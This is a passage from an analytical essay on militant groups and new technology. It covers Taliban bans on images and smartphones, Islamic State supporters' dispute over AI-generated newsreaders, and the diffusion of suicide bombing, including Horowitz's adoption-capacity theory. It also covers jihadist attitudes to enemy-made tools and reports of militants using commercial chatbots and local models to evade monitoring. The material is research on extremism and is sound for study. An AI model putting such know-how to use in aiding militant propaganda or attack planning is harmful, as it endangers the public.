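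The ban has spread slowly, province by province. KabulNow's *Taliban Ban Images of Living Beings in Herat* (2025) counted 22 of the country's 34 provinces under the ban in September 2025, and by December it covered 23. A media official who attended a meeting about the ban told KabulNow (2025) that Taliban authorities attributed the order to the supreme leader and called disobedience a sin. KabulNow's *Taliban Ban Broadcast of Images of Living Beings in Kapisa* (2026) reported in January that Kapisa had become the 25th province and that its state television station now broadcast only radio. The figure was still 25 on 5 December 2026, when Express News' *افغان طالبان رجیم میں آزادی صحافت سلب* (2026) relayed a protest by Reporters Without Borders. Police in Uruzgan, one of the 25, had held five journalists for more than ten hours on 27 November for filming an event without permission. More than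 two years after the leader signed the law, nine provinces have no announced ban.

The hadiths did not change, and Akhundzada, who has led the Taliban since 2016, presided over years of video propaganda before he outlawed images. The Taliban's circumstances changed in 2021, when it won the war. One explanation is that Akhundzada always thought pictures sinful and tolerated them as a wartime necessity, so the permission lapsed when the war ended. Another is that pictures helped the Taliban as an insurgency but threaten it as a government, and that it can use religion as a respectable reason for censorship.

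Religious doctrine and censorship probably each explain part of the order. Censorship cannot explain why shopkeepers in Kabul have to hide the faces of mannequins, which have no political content. RFE/RL's *Censored Fish, Tinfoil Mannequins* shows one wrapped in tinfoil outside a menswear store in December 2025. But an order that applied doctrine consistently would also bind the leadership's own publicists. Some officials do refuse to be photographed or filmed, as Dawn reported in 2024, but others have continued to post pictures of their meetings and foreign visits.

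### From pictures to phones

The image ban also pushed communication onto private devices. The Afghanistan Journalists Center (AFJC 2026) reports that smartphone use of Facebook, X, Instagram and WhatsApp surged after 2024. In June 2026 Akhundzada restricted smartphones too, first verbally and then through a directive from the military courts. Michigan Public's *Taliban declares war on smartphones* (2026) says the order applies to government employees, judges, police and soldiers, who may still use basic phones without cameras. Officials smash any smartphone they find, and only a written decree from Akhundzada can exempt its owner.

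Political control is more likely to be the main motive. In early June, Taliban forces in Herat reportedly fired on people protesting against the arrest of women over their dress, and video of the shooting spread online before the authorities could contain it. The Afghanistan Journalists Center dates the leader's instruction to 8 June, very close to the protests. But the protests may only have hastened an existing plan, because a government employee in Herat said his office had restricted phones for months.

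Obedience has been uneven. *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026), from UNAMA, the United Nations mission in Kabul, found that some departments read the order as a ban on smartphones in the office and others as a ban on owning one. A police spokesman in Kunduz stopped posting on Facebook. An information official in the same province gave up his smartphone but said he would post from a laptop after office hours. The government's chief spokesman stayed active on X. Life.ru's *Лидер Афганистана запретил талибам пользоваться смартфонами* (2026), citing the Afghan newspaper Hasht-e Subh, reports that Akhundzada repeated the ban at a meeting in the defence ministry on 18 November. This suggests that fighters were still using smartphones five months after he banned them.

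None of these orders mentions AI. A Taliban official who obeys the June order loses the easiest way to reach a chatbot, but he could still use one on a laptop.

### The newsreader of March 2024

Unlike the Taliban of the 1990s, the Islamic State never banned pictures. Film was its best-known product, and its supporters did not object to video in general when AI presenters arrived. Generative AI was not new to them either. In August 2023, Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet that advises supporters on technology and security, had already published a guide to using ChatGPT safely. Broekaert and Clarke note in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the guide did not discuss whether Muslims may use ChatGPT.

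The dispute began on 26 March 2024, four days after the Moscow concert hall attack, when a user known as Hisad posted a video in the main discussion room of the Islamic State's server on Rocket.Chat. Supporters had used the messaging system as a refuge since 2019. In the video, an AI-generated man in military uniform read a press review in Arabic of the group's statements about the attack. Borgonovo (2024), in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, counted five such videos by 1 May. Hisad used one kind of tool to generate the figure, another to turn a script into speech and a third to move the lips. Later presenters wore civilian Islamic dress, and from the second video on Hisad added a personal logo, as a media outlet would.

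The text came from official sources such as Amaq, the Islamic State's news agency, and al-Naba, its weekly newspaper. The pictures behind it were less reliable. Some dated from 2017, and Hisad had cropped out the captions that would have shown this. One video showed a picture from Mozambique during a bulletin about Nigeria.

*ISKP* (2024), by Afghan Witness, a project that monitors Afghanistan through open sources, reports two objections from other users. Some called the videos haram, or forbidden, because they copied and animated a human being. The second objection was that developers had trained the speech software on recordings that would include "murtadeen", or apostates, and that a non-Muslim's voice may not recite the Quran or read the Islamic State's news.

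Hisad answered the first complaint by blurring the presenter's face, which is enough if only the head counts as an image. Some users replied that any animated human was forbidden, with or without a face. As a precedent, they cited *The daily life of Muawiyah and Salem*, an animated series that another pro-Islamic State outlet had begun in March 2024. It disappeared from the group's archives after three episodes, though Afghan Witness could not confirm why. The critics then suggested that Hisad read the news in person over an animation of the Islamic State's flag. This would meet both objections, because a flag has no soul and the voice would belong to a believer. Television stations in Takhar adopted almost the same arrangement that October, under threat of prosecution.

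Hisad ignored the advice and kept posting AI newscasts. Nobody on the server seems to have had the authority to stop him, or to have done more than argue with him.

It is less clear how widely supporters shared the objections. Borgonovo found that most reactions were favourable. One user asked for an English version, another asked which agency had made the film, and only one pressed Hisad to blur the face. Afghan Witness, writing six weeks later, describes a more divided community. Both accounts rest on reading chats in which a few people write a great deal, and neither counts how many users held each view. At a minimum, some supporters cared enough about the rule to make a producer alter his work, though not enough of them objected to make him stop.

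In May 2024 another group, calling itself Khurasan TV, took up the format. Between 18 and 20 May it released a Pashto newscast claiming an attack in Bamyan province that had killed three Spanish tourists. At least eight videos followed, using ready-made presenters from commercial software. Afghan Witness found no sign that Khurasan TV worked with the established outlets of the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and the videos hardly circulated beyond an invitation-only channel and reposts on X. The last appeared on 6 June. The channel then became unreachable, possibly because moderators had removed it.

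Afghan Witness concluded that AI newscasts were probably a passing fashion among younger supporters. The format did fade, but the image rule doesn't fully explain why. The rule's clearest measurable effect is that one face was blurred. Khurasan TV also had a tiny audience, moderators may have removed its channel, and a synthetic newsreader is duller propaganda than footage of a real attack.

### A religious duty, withdrawn

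About a year later, in June 2025, *Voice of Khorasan* published the first guidance on AI from any branch of the Islamic State. It called AI *fard al-ayn*, an individual duty, which every believer must perform personally, like the five daily prayers. Islamic law distinguishes this from a communal duty, such as the funeral prayer, which the whole community fulfills if enough people perform it. Taken literally, the label meant that even believers without a computer were sinning, which would explain why rival jihadists laughed at it.

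The al-Azaim Media Foundation, the Afghan branch's publisher, withdrew the label and said in a short statement that it had been a mistake, but left the article in place. Broekaert and Clarke describe the article as a mixture of religion and security advice. It opened with people whom Israel had killed with AI-guided weapons in Gaza, cited the Quran on handling information from doubtful sources carefully, compared chatbots for privacy, and warned believers against relying on them carelessly. The uses it recommended were innocuous, such as coming up with ideas for a modest-fashion business. It mentioned media campaigns and translation only in passing and did not mention attack planning. A detection tool classified the passage urging readers to adopt AI as entirely AI-written.

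Neither the label nor its withdrawal settled the argument of 2024. The editors said that Muslims ought to understand AI, while Hisad's critics had asked whether a believer may animate a human being. A person can consistently agree with the editors and still object to the AI newsreader, so the retraction isn't evidence that the image rule won. The permission came nearly two years after supporters began to use generative tools, so it approved the practice retroactively.

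The magazine's later silence is no evidence of doubt either. *Four Years of Voice of Khurasan* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, says that the June issue followed a three-month gap and was the last of 2025. It attributes the silence to arrests, including that of the branch's spokesman, and to a Europol-led police operation that wrecked the branch's online networks. Broekaert and Clarke mention a further issue with another bulletin on AI, which is hard to reconcile with that chronology. Either way, police action reduced the guidance far more than any theological objection did.

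The same magazine shows that a group's overall strictness is a poor predictor of its position on images. The Afghan branch denounces the Taliban as traitors to Islam and calls for perpetual war, yet its magazine is full of modern collages, some of which show signs of generative AI. The Taliban, whom it considers lax, have banned images of people and animals from broadcasts in most of the country.

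### Whether the rule reaches private use

The evidence does not establish that the rule covers only what a movement shows the world and not what its members do in private. Islamic State operatives were teaching Boko Haram's commanders to use chatbots in the same period that supporters on Rocket.Chat were arguing over a newsreader's face, which is consistent with that reading. But the commanders in Nigeria and the Rocket.Chat users were different people, and there is no evidence that the commanders knew of the argument or had concluded that they were exempt.

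The overlap in time also fits two different accounts of the rule. The rule may cover only depictions of living beings, so that a typed question falls outside it whether or not anyone is watching. Or members may ignore the rule when others can't see them, in which case it wouldn't restrict private pictures either. A researcher would need cases of public AI text and private AI pictures to tell these accounts apart.

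The evidence on public text supports the narrower scope. *Voice of Khorasan* apparently printed AI-written prose for the entire movement to read, and the reported ridicule was about the label of religious duty. The evidence on private pictures is much weaker. The Kandahar portraits show that men who enforced the ban would break it in a back room, but the portraits are more than twenty years old and were taken with cameras, not made with AI. On Rocket.Chat, Borgonovo saw several users say that they had tried to make propaganda with AI, and nobody rebuked them. That suggests users tolerated such experiments, though some of the experiments may not have depicted people.

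The complaint about unbelievers' voices is a harder case, because if the sin lies in using software that learned from non-Muslims, almost every chatbot is forbidden, even in private. Hisad's critics applied this argument only to voices that recite scripture or read the group's news. When Broekaert and Clarke examined the server in April 2026, they found supporters recommending models that run on a user's own computer. The supporters said a company could otherwise report their questions to the police. The available evidence suggests that chatbot users on the server worried much more about surveillance than about sin.

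The image rule restricts depictions of people and probably has almost no effect on planning, translation or coding, so the newsreader dispute is not a reason to expect less AI-assisted attack planning. Other norms can affect private use. In Asia Times, Harmouch described posts that scorned people who relied on AI for religious research. The Taliban's order on smartphones affects the phones officials carry, because a government with courts and inspectors can enforce a rule that Hisad's critics could only recommend.

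### Fan videos in 2026

By 2026 some young supporters were animating human figures without any apparent concern for the rule. In a six-month study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found 150 AI-made videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total, an average of about 36,000 per video. It published the findings on 8 September 2026 as *Generation 'Slop Jihad'*; "slop" is slang for low-quality, mass-produced AI content.

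The makers borrowed formats that were already popular. One kind of video uses the World Cup "fan cam" template to seat a jihadist attacker in a football crowd, and one example had 187,000 views. Another kind shows attackers dancing in unison. The most common subject was Zahran Hashim, who led the Easter bombings that killed 269 people in Sri Lanka in 2019. Videos show him playing the piano, working as a DJ and attending a weigh-in for a cage fight.

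In a third format, some accounts run official Islamic State footage through filters that turn the people in it into cartoons. One account posted 25 of these between June and August 2026, and they drew more than 137,000 views. Under the reasoning jurists used to permit photography, the filters make the footage less acceptable, because they turn a captured image, which many scholars allow, into a drawn one, which the hadiths most plainly condemn. The makers had practical reasons to use cartoons, which appeal to the young and seem to pass platforms' moderation more easily, although ISD could not say why.

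Many of these people don't claim to follow the rule. ISD divides the makers into supporters of jihadist groups, whom it calls purists; members of an online fandom of mass killers that celebrates attacks on Christians; and trolls who want attention. Only the purists claim to live by the Islamic State's or al-Qaeda's standards, and the total of 150 includes all three groups, so it can't show how many purists broke the rule. ISD also searched for the names of known attackers and ideologues, so it was bound to find videos of people. The search would have missed supporters who used their own voices over an image of a flag, as Hisad's critics wished.

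Still, purists animate human beings far more freely than Hisad did. ISD concludes that younger supporters have disregarded the groups' own guidance to use AI responsibly. Afghan Witness was therefore wrong to expect AI propaganda to be a passing trend among the young, but its prediction that established outlets would hold back has proved more accurate. ISD counts more than 107 unofficial outlets that support the Islamic State, most of which have kept to similar standards of design and narrative. Habit and a wish to look official could explain that as easily as religious scruple. The image rule will probably delay AI presenters at such outlets, where editors have a reputation to protect, but cause almost no delay among anonymous teenagers on TikTok.

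## Suicide attacks as a test of doctrine against organisation

Islamic law forbids suicide at least as firmly as it forbids images of living beings, yet Islamist militants became the main users of suicide attacks. The tactic has been spreading since the early 1980s, but most groups that knew of it never took it up. *Killing Without Dying* (Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca, 2005) cites a count in which only 113 of 7,053 terrorist incidents were suicide bombings, most of them by a handful of organisations.

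Because some groups adopted suicide attacks and many didn't, researchers can compare two explanations. If doctrine decides adoption, groups should adopt the tactic once their beliefs permit it. If organisation decides it, groups with the same beliefs should differ according to how easily they can change the way they recruit, train and plan. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Michael Horowitz, 2010), the best-known statistical comparison, mostly supports the organisational explanation.

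### How clerics separated martyrdom from suicide

Munir (2008), in *Suicide attacks and Islamic law*, quotes the hadiths behind the prohibition of suicide. In one, God bars a wounded man from paradise because he took his own life. In another, a person who commits suicide repeats the act endlessly in hell.

The same legal tradition honours soldiers who accept near-certain death. Muhammad al-Shaybani, an eighth-century jurist, allowed a man with no hope of surviving to charge into enemy ranks if doing so would harm or demoralise the enemy or encourage his own side. Ibn Taymiyya, writing around 1300, reported that all four Sunni schools of law permitted such charges even when the soldier knew he would die, provided the army benefited. Modern defenders of suicide attacks also cite Bara ibn Malik, a companion of the Prophet, who survived after his fellow soldiers catapulted him over the wall of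 an enemy fort so that he could open the gates.

Defenders of suicide attacks therefore had to justify only the step from a soldier whom the enemy kills to one who kills himself. Muhammad Husayn Fadlallah, the Lebanese Shia cleric who acted as Hezbollah's spiritual mentor, denied that the step mattered. In a lecture quoted in *Sacrifice and Self-Martyrdom in Shi'ite Lebanon* (Kramer, 1991), he asked how a fighter who goes into battle expecting to die after killing ten enemies differs from one who sets out to kill ten knowing he will die in the act. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, a prominent Sunni preacher based in Qatar, also argued that a person who commits suicide has lost hope in God, while the bomber is full of that hope.

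The mufti of Saudi Arabia, Abd al-Aziz Al al-Sheikh, rejected suicide attacks altogether in 2001. He said he knew of nothing in religious law that allowed them and feared they were merely a way of killing oneself, according to Feldner's *Debating the Religious, Political and Moral Legitimacy of Suicide Bombings*. Munir objects more to bombers disguising themselves as civilians. He considers this treachery, which the Prophet forbade his armies, and adds that such bombers usually kill people whom the law protects. He accepts that soldiers who don't pose as civilians may carry out suicide attacks on enemy soldiers, although elsewhere he requires that the enemy cause the attacker's death.

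*What Do We Know About Suicide Bombing* notes that the sociologist Émile Durkheim counted both the soldier who goes to certain death and the martyr as suicides. By that definition, the classical jurists had already approved some suicides, and the modern clerics were approving more. The texts could be read as permitting or forbidding the attacks, and some clerics took both positions at different times. Muhammad Tantawi, the head of Cairo's leading Sunni university, al-Azhar, first endorsed the attacks and then changed his position several times, while scholars at al-Azhar's research centre published a ruling in favour.

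### Rulings and practice in Lebanon

Hezbollah made suicide attacks famous in October 1983, when a truck bomb killed 241 Americans in Beirut. One of the movement's clerics later said the bombers acted because Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, permitted it. Kramer infers from the bombers' biographies and clerics' statements that this permission covered only males who were old enough to answer for their acts and unmarried, because a husband's death would infringe the rights of his wife and children. At least the restriction to males held under pressure. After Bilal Fahs, a 17-year-old from the rival Shia movement Amal, blew himself up in June 1984, his fiancée campaigned publicly for permission to do the same and found no cleric who would give it.

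Hezbollah and Amal competed to sponsor more suicide attacks, and planning suffered. As the attacks killed fewer enemies, Fadlallah ruled in 1985 that such an operation was unlawful unless it could "convulse the enemy" and achieve results worth at least the believer's life. The two movements then carried out only a few more, at wide intervals.

The ruling may have hastened the change in behaviour, which came after it and while both movements still had weapons and recruits. But the timing can't show by how much, because Fadlallah ruled as he did when the attacks had begun to fail and for that reason, and commanders could see the failures too. If permission depends on military results, it will end at about the time a purely practical commander would lose interest in the attacks.

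### The spread to Hamas and al-Qaeda

Sunni militants had an ideologue's approval for suicide attacks before they are known to have used them. Abdallah Azzam, the Palestinian preacher who promoted the Afghan war against the Soviet Union to Arab volunteers, was apparently the first Sunni radical to recommend such attacks, according to Oasis Center's *Suicide Bombings and Martyrdom in Islam* (2016). He called them "suicide attacks"; the phrase "martyrdom operations" became popular only in the late 1990s. Yet there is no evidence that any radical Muslims carried out a suicide attack in Afghanistan during that war. Azzam's approval was not enough, perhaps because the militants saw no need for such attacks or had no one to teach them.

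In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them members of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement founded at the end of 1987. They apparently trained there with Hezbollah, and within about two years Hamas was carrying out suicide bombings in Israel. The leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, later confirmed in an interview that his organisation had borrowed the idea from Hezbollah. Both Palestinian groups are Sunni and Hezbollah is Shia, but this serious religious difference did not stop them from learning from it.

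Al-Qaeda, a Sunni group, also learned from Shia Hezbollah. In the mid-1990s Osama bin Laden sent senior operatives to Hezbollah to study the 1983 Beirut bombing, and al-Qaeda attacked the American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Horowitz emphasises that al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but still needed practical knowledge that it could get only from people who had carried out such attacks.

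The written justifications often came after the event. Yusuf al-Ayyiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda in Saudi Arabia, defended the tactic in a tract about Hawa Barayev, a Chechen woman who carried out a suicide attack in June 2000. He later wrote another defending the attacks of 11 September 2001. At least in the Chechen case, this was retroactive approval, in which the centre permits something the periphery has already done. The order is less clear for Hamas. Al-Monitor's *Hamas leaders reject fatwa forbidding suicide attacks* (2016) reports that the bombings followed fatwas, or religious rulings, above all from Qaradawi, but the defence by him that Munir quotes dates from 1997.

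Qaradawi withdrew his permission for suicide attacks in November 2016. In the 1990s he had praised them as the supreme form of jihad. By 2009, according to MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media, he was arguing in a book that Islamic law prohibited them except in the special circumstances of the Palestinians. The announcement of the 2016 ruling said that this exception had lapsed because Palestinians now had missiles that could reach deep into Israel. Some Hamas officials told Al-Monitor that they understood, but a spokesman for the movement, which had welcomed the original permission, said it reserved the right to use "all methods of resistance".

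Dissent from within the jihadist movement did no better. Abu Basir al-Tartusi, a Syrian cleric living in Britain, turned against suicide attacks around the time of the London bombings of July 2005, arguing that ambushes did the enemy more damage. MEMRI's *Expatriate Syrian Salafi Sheikh Al-Tartusi Comes Out Against Suicide Attacks* recounts the many objections he received from supporters of the attacks. A Saudi columnist accused him of fearing deportation.

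Groups did not have to be religious to use suicide attacks. Hezbollah carried out only about a quarter of those in Lebanon between 1983 and 1986, and secular parties were responsible for some of the others. The Tamil Tigers, separatists in Sri Lanka with no Islamic ties, carried out 191 between 1981 and 2003, compared with 224 by all Middle Eastern groups combined. Kramer nevertheless argues in *Suicide Terrorism* that secular groups would probably not have adopted the tactic on their own. In his account, someone first had to supply a "moral logic", a new interpretation of Islam that Muslims had never developed even under harsh colonial rule. His earlier article cites research on anticolonial "religious suicide" in India, Indonesia and the Philippines, which makes the break with the past look less sharp. But those attackers usually fought until their enemies killed them, which classical jurists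 permitted.

### Adoption capacity theory

Horowitz set out to explain why most groups didn't adopt suicide bombing. Earlier work had often examined only the groups that did. Robert Pape, whose work is the best-known example, concluded that foreign occupation drives the tactic, but a researcher can't tell whether occupation makes the difference without looking at occupied groups that didn't adopt it.

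Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, first developed for state militaries, holds that an innovation makes financial and organisational demands on the group adopting it. The financial demand is how much money the group must raise for each unit of the new capability, and the organisational demand is how far it must change its recruitment, training, planning and hierarchy. Under the theory, expensive innovations spread mainly to rich organisations, while those requiring major internal changes spread mainly to flexible ones.

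The materials for a suicide bomb cost about $150, according to a figure Horowitz cites, but the attacks place heavy demands on an organisation. A group must find people who will certainly die, train them differently from fighters expected to evade capture, and replace them afterwards. It may also lose experienced members. Commanders whose prestige rests on hijackings or remote-controlled bombs stand to lose status, and in a long-established group more of them are in a position to object. Horowitz borrows a comparison from business, where successful firms are often very good at improving existing products but struggle when a new product makes their old skills irrelevant.

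Horowitz therefore predicted that younger groups would adopt suicide attacks more readily. He also predicted more adoption among groups with ties to existing adopters and among religious groups, which can pass knowledge to each other across borders. His data came from a RAND Corporation terrorism database covering 1968 to 2006. Of 823 groups, he kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, to exclude groups that existed in name only. Forty-one of the 233 had used suicide attacks. He measured a group's age as the number of years from its founding to 2006, and recorded its declared motives, its region and whether it had strong ties to al-Qaeda.

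He used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of adoption while holding the others constant. With motive, region and al-Qaeda ties in the model, each extra year of age lowered a group's odds by roughly 5 percent. Religious motivation and strong ties to al-Qaeda each multiplied the odds by more than six. Nationalist motives made no reliable difference, which counts against Pape's argument.

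Horowitz then let the effect of age differ between religious and other groups, and found nearly all of it among the religious ones. A religious group in its first five years had a 50 to 60 percent chance of being an adopter. That chance was 27 percent at fifteen years, 15 percent at twenty-two, and under 1 percent for the oldest group in the data. For non-religious groups, it was about 8 percent for young groups and 6 percent for old ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

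Horowitz attributes the large effect of religion to networks, because religious militants meet, train together and trust one another. But religion could have the same effect if preachers promised martyrs paradise and argued that the ban on suicide did not apply. His data cannot distinguish these explanations because they record whether a group was religious but not what its clerics had ruled. They also cannot separate the effect of Islam from that of religion in general, because 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic and none of the other six adopted suicide attacks. The study shows that organisation may matter among groups with similar beliefs, but it does not show that belief is unimportant.

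### Why the Provisional IRA and ETA abstained

The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969, and ETA, which fought for an independent Basque state, were among the most capable groups in the data, but neither adopted suicide attacks. Both were expert bomb-makers and operated for years after the Beirut bombings had shown how effective the tactic could be. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares them to successful companies that were too stuck in their routines to adapt. Yasser Arafat's Fatah, the third of the old leading organisations, adopted suicide attacks only during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, almost two decades after the tactic first appeared.

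For the IRA, Horowitz points to a command structure modelled on a regular army and to the standards in its documents for judging its own operations. One was the safety of its members, whom it called volunteers, and suicide attacks cannot meet that standard. The standard is also a norm, so both explanations can use it. Horowitz counts it as an organisational constraint because it was part of how the IRA worked, while a scholar of doctrine would count it as a belief about what the organisation owed its members.

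The IRA did not adopt suicide attacks, although its leaders understood the advantages of a bomb with a driver. In October 1990 it held a man's family hostage and forced him to drive a bomb to an army checkpoint, where the explosion killed him. It dropped that method soon afterwards, after outrage among its own supporters. It probably also had some members willing to die, since IRA prisoners had starved themselves to death in 1981, although they killed nobody else.

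ETA's case is more direct evidence of a rule. Its members tried at least five times to kill the king of Spain, and at one point a militant offered to die in an attack on him. Police later intercepted the reply from one of ETA's leaders, José Javier Arizcuren, who wrote that the leadership did not agree "in principle" with a militant blowing himself up in a car. He suggested a very dangerous shooting instead, from which the man might still escape. The leadership refused even though ETA had a volunteer, a target and the explosives. Arizcuren gave no reason, so his objection could have been moral, or it could have come from the habits of an organisation that had always planned for its members to get away.

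FARC, the Colombian guerrilla movement, was by comparison willing to mount a suicide attack but unable to, because it had no volunteer. In 2002 it wanted to crash an aircraft into the presidential palace and offered $2 million to the family of any pilot who would do it. Police foiled the plan.

Horowitz's estimates give little support to the idea that age explains why the IRA and ETA did not adopt suicide bombing. He codes both as non-religious, and non-religious groups were unlikely to adopt it whether they were young or old. He acknowledges that his argument in these cases depends on how narrowly a group defines its task, which he could not measure. The Real IRA, a younger group with the same beliefs, broke away in 1997, when suicide bombing was well known, and did not adopt it either. One small splinter group is weak evidence, especially as most young secular groups also abstained, but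 its restraint is easier to explain by shared republican norms or the expectations of shared supporters than by the rigidity of an old bureaucracy.

Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca are also sceptical of norms, but for a different reason. They call norms "soft constraints" at best, because groups that want to change their behaviour find excuses to do so. Hamas pledged in the early 1990s not to kill civilians and abandoned the pledge in 1994. Muslim clerics waived the rules against women's participation as soon as Palestinian women began to carry out bombings. Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca add that fear of losing support, or the availability of an easier method, usually produces the same visible behaviour as a norm, and they prefer those explanations because researchers can measure them.

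### Critics and later tests

The most thorough criticism comes from Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014). Horowitz replied, and they answered in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They point out that he measures a group's age from its founding date alone, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year counts as 23 years old, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted just as long counts as one. A recent founding date may also reflect something other than flexibility. Eighteen of the 41 adopters formed after 11 September 2001, when some militants probably founded groups with suicide attacks already in mind.

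Horowitz answered that his central prediction concerned whether a group formed before or after suicide attacks appeared in the early 1980s. He ran new tests that excluded groups that had disappeared before 1987 and controlled for when each group was last active. Gilli and Gilli replied that these tests still can't distinguish flexible groups from groups that formed when others were already using the tactic. They also used size as a measure of rigidity, since research on business innovation often finds that large firms adapt badly. Larger militant groups were no less likely to adopt suicide attacks, and in some tests they were more likely to.

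Gilli and Gilli's objection to Horowitz's treatment of motive matters most for the question of norms. Horowitz assumed that all militant groups have an inherent interest in a tactic this effective, so he counted every group that abstained as unable to adopt it, including any that had the capacity but refused on principle. Gilli and Gilli tried to measure motive by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that well-protected enemies are harder to hit by ordinary means. Groups facing such armies adopted suicide attacks more often, and when this measure was included, organisational flexibility was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. The measure is rough, as Horowitz objected, because most suicide attacks hit fixed targets rather than vehicles, and the figures stop in 2001. But about three-quarters of the attacks did strike military,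 police or government targets.

Robert Braun and Michael Genkin offer a third explanation in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (2014). They combine case studies, surveys and experiments to argue that the tactic is easier for a group to adopt in collectivist cultures, which put the community before the individual, partly because volunteers are easier to recruit. If they are right, a norm in the surrounding society determines part of what Horowitz calls capacity.

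The finding about ties between groups has held up better than the finding about age. Nearly every adopter up to 2006 had some connection to an earlier one, and the cases of Hamas and al-Qaeda show how the teaching happened. Horowitz concedes that some groups may have sought out teachers after deciding to adopt, though even then the need for a teacher could delay them. In an interview with the think tank CNAS (2010), he left open whether researchers could get enough evidence to observe the internal resistance that his theory describes.

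### Whether the result carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test for AI, and several of the premises behind Horowitz's result do not hold for a chatbot.

The first is that every suicide attack uses up a member, and most of the reorganisation that Horowitz describes follows from that. A commander who asks a chatbot to translate a message loses nobody and doesn't need a new kind of recruit. For this sort of use, AI resembles the incremental improvements that established organisations usually handle well, so older groups should be at little disadvantage and might even have an advantage. Boko Haram, founded around 2002, fits this expectation. It was about twenty years old when the Islamic State began training its fighters to use AI, and it took up the tools within a year or two. Age is hard to measure, though, because ISWAP, one of its factions, could be dated from Boko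 Haram's founding or from the split of 2016.

Suicide attacks are also harder to hide than private uses of AI. A group can hardly conceal from its followers for long that it sends members to their deaths, although Hezbollah at first attributed its 1982 attack in Tyre to time bombs and named the driver only in 1985. The bomber's family, rival movements and hostile clerics all demand a justification. A fighter who privately types a question into an AI system faces no such demand, and his leaders can tolerate the practice for years without consulting a scholar. Doctrine should therefore influence private uses of AI less than it influenced suicide attacks, and less than it influences uses that followers can see.

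Suicide attacks are also irreversible for the attacker, so leaders have to settle the moral question before the first attempt or defend it immediately afterwards. An organisation can still abandon the method, as Algeria's Armed Islamic Group did after using it once, in January 1995. With AI, individuals can also experiment and stop. This makes a long period of scattered trials without any ruling much more likely, and outside observers could easily mistake it for abstention.

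The premise about money carries over from suicide attacks to AI, since basic use of either costs little. The value of teachers carries over at least in part. A chatbot can explain how to use itself, so a lone user may need no outside help. But Boko Haram's leaders learned to use AI from visiting Islamic State operatives, much as Hamas had learned suicide bombing from Hezbollah, and they set up staffed units. In forecasting whether a group will adopt AI to that degree, its ties to experienced users should probably carry more weight than its age.

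Horowitz's assumption that every group wants the innovation is even less likely to hold for AI. Militants could agree on what a suicide attack was for, but the uses of AI range from propaganda to bookkeeping, and a group may have good practical reasons to want one and ignore another. A study that compared groups by whether they "use AI" would repeat the problem Gilli and Gilli identified, and would count groups that do not want AI, or are forbidden to use it, as incapable of adopting it.

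## Distrust of the people who make AI

The rules on images and suicide attacks apply to what a person makes or does. Under other norms, a phone, a vaccine or a chatbot is suspect because of who built it, whatever it does. In 2024, some Islamic State supporters objected on these grounds to newsreader voices that developers had trained on recordings of unbelievers. A strict norm of this kind could restrict AI far more than the image rule does, because nearly every capable chatbot comes from an American or Chinese company, and a member would break the norm even by typing a question in private.

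### Jihadists and enemy-made objects

*Violent Extremist Innovation* (Argentino, Maher and Winter, 2021) compares beliefs about technological innovation in Salafi-jihadism, the strict Sunni current that includes al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and in the violent far right in Western countries. The study, by the radicalisation research centre ICSR at King's College London, draws on ideological texts, propaganda and online discussions. It also traces how members of each movement came to use drones and to drive vehicles into crowds.

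Researchers have found that jihadists mostly treat material objects as neutral. Ibn Baz, a Saudi scholar, wrote that an invention becomes forbidden when it is put to a forbidden use, not because somebody invented it. A decorative crucifix expresses a Christian view of life, so a jihadist must reject it, but a mobile phone is not a sign of its user's beliefs. By this reasoning, it doesn't matter if an American company sold the phone, Israelis designed it and a Chinese factory assembled it.

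Supporters still dislike buying from enemies. In early 2021 some of them asked on Islamic State forums whether they could take COVID-19 vaccines developed by Christian, Hindu and Buddhist scientists. Argentino and colleagues report that the group officially preferred a vaccine made by Muslims but allowed others if there wasn't one. Their evidence for this ruling is weak, because they cite an issue of the group's newspaper from February 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine existed. Either the date is wrong or the newspaper stated a more general principle. Their source for the distinction between neutral and cultural objects, Taqiuddin an-Nabhani, is also an imperfect fit, because he founded Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist movement separate from the jihadists.

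Jihadists' behavior supports the claim better than these citations do. The Islamic State bought its drones in shops, and in 2019 a coalition in Syria with links to al-Qaeda raised money for modern weapons regardless of who made them. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the systems that former Boko Haram members described using. American companies make all four, which does not seem to have troubled the commanders. According to ICSR's *Understanding Salafi‑Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (2021), jihadists who argue about technology argue over how to use it and how it affects civilians.

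Argentino and colleagues write that jihadists believe God commands them to innovate in every sphere of life except religion. This helps to explain the posts Harmouch found on channels linked to al-Qaeda, which scorned people who relied on AI for religious research. Unlike a phone, a chatbot produces opinions when it answers questions about scripture. An al-Qaeda supporter could therefore approve of using a chatbot to translate a statement but think it shameful to ask one what the Quran requires.

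Mainstream scholars have similar worries. Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* reports that Egypt's official fatwa body ruled against relying on AI alone to interpret the Quran, fearing guesswork and error, and told Muslims to consult qualified scholars. This objection is about competence and authority, so a chatbot made by devout Muslims would not remove it. The al-Qaeda posts also seem to attack the user's learning more than the software's makers. Neither objection gives a forecaster much reason to expect fewer attacks. Al-Qaeda's scorn may even help the movement, since a recruit who takes his doubts to a preacher instead of a chatbot stays under its influence.

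### The far right's complaint

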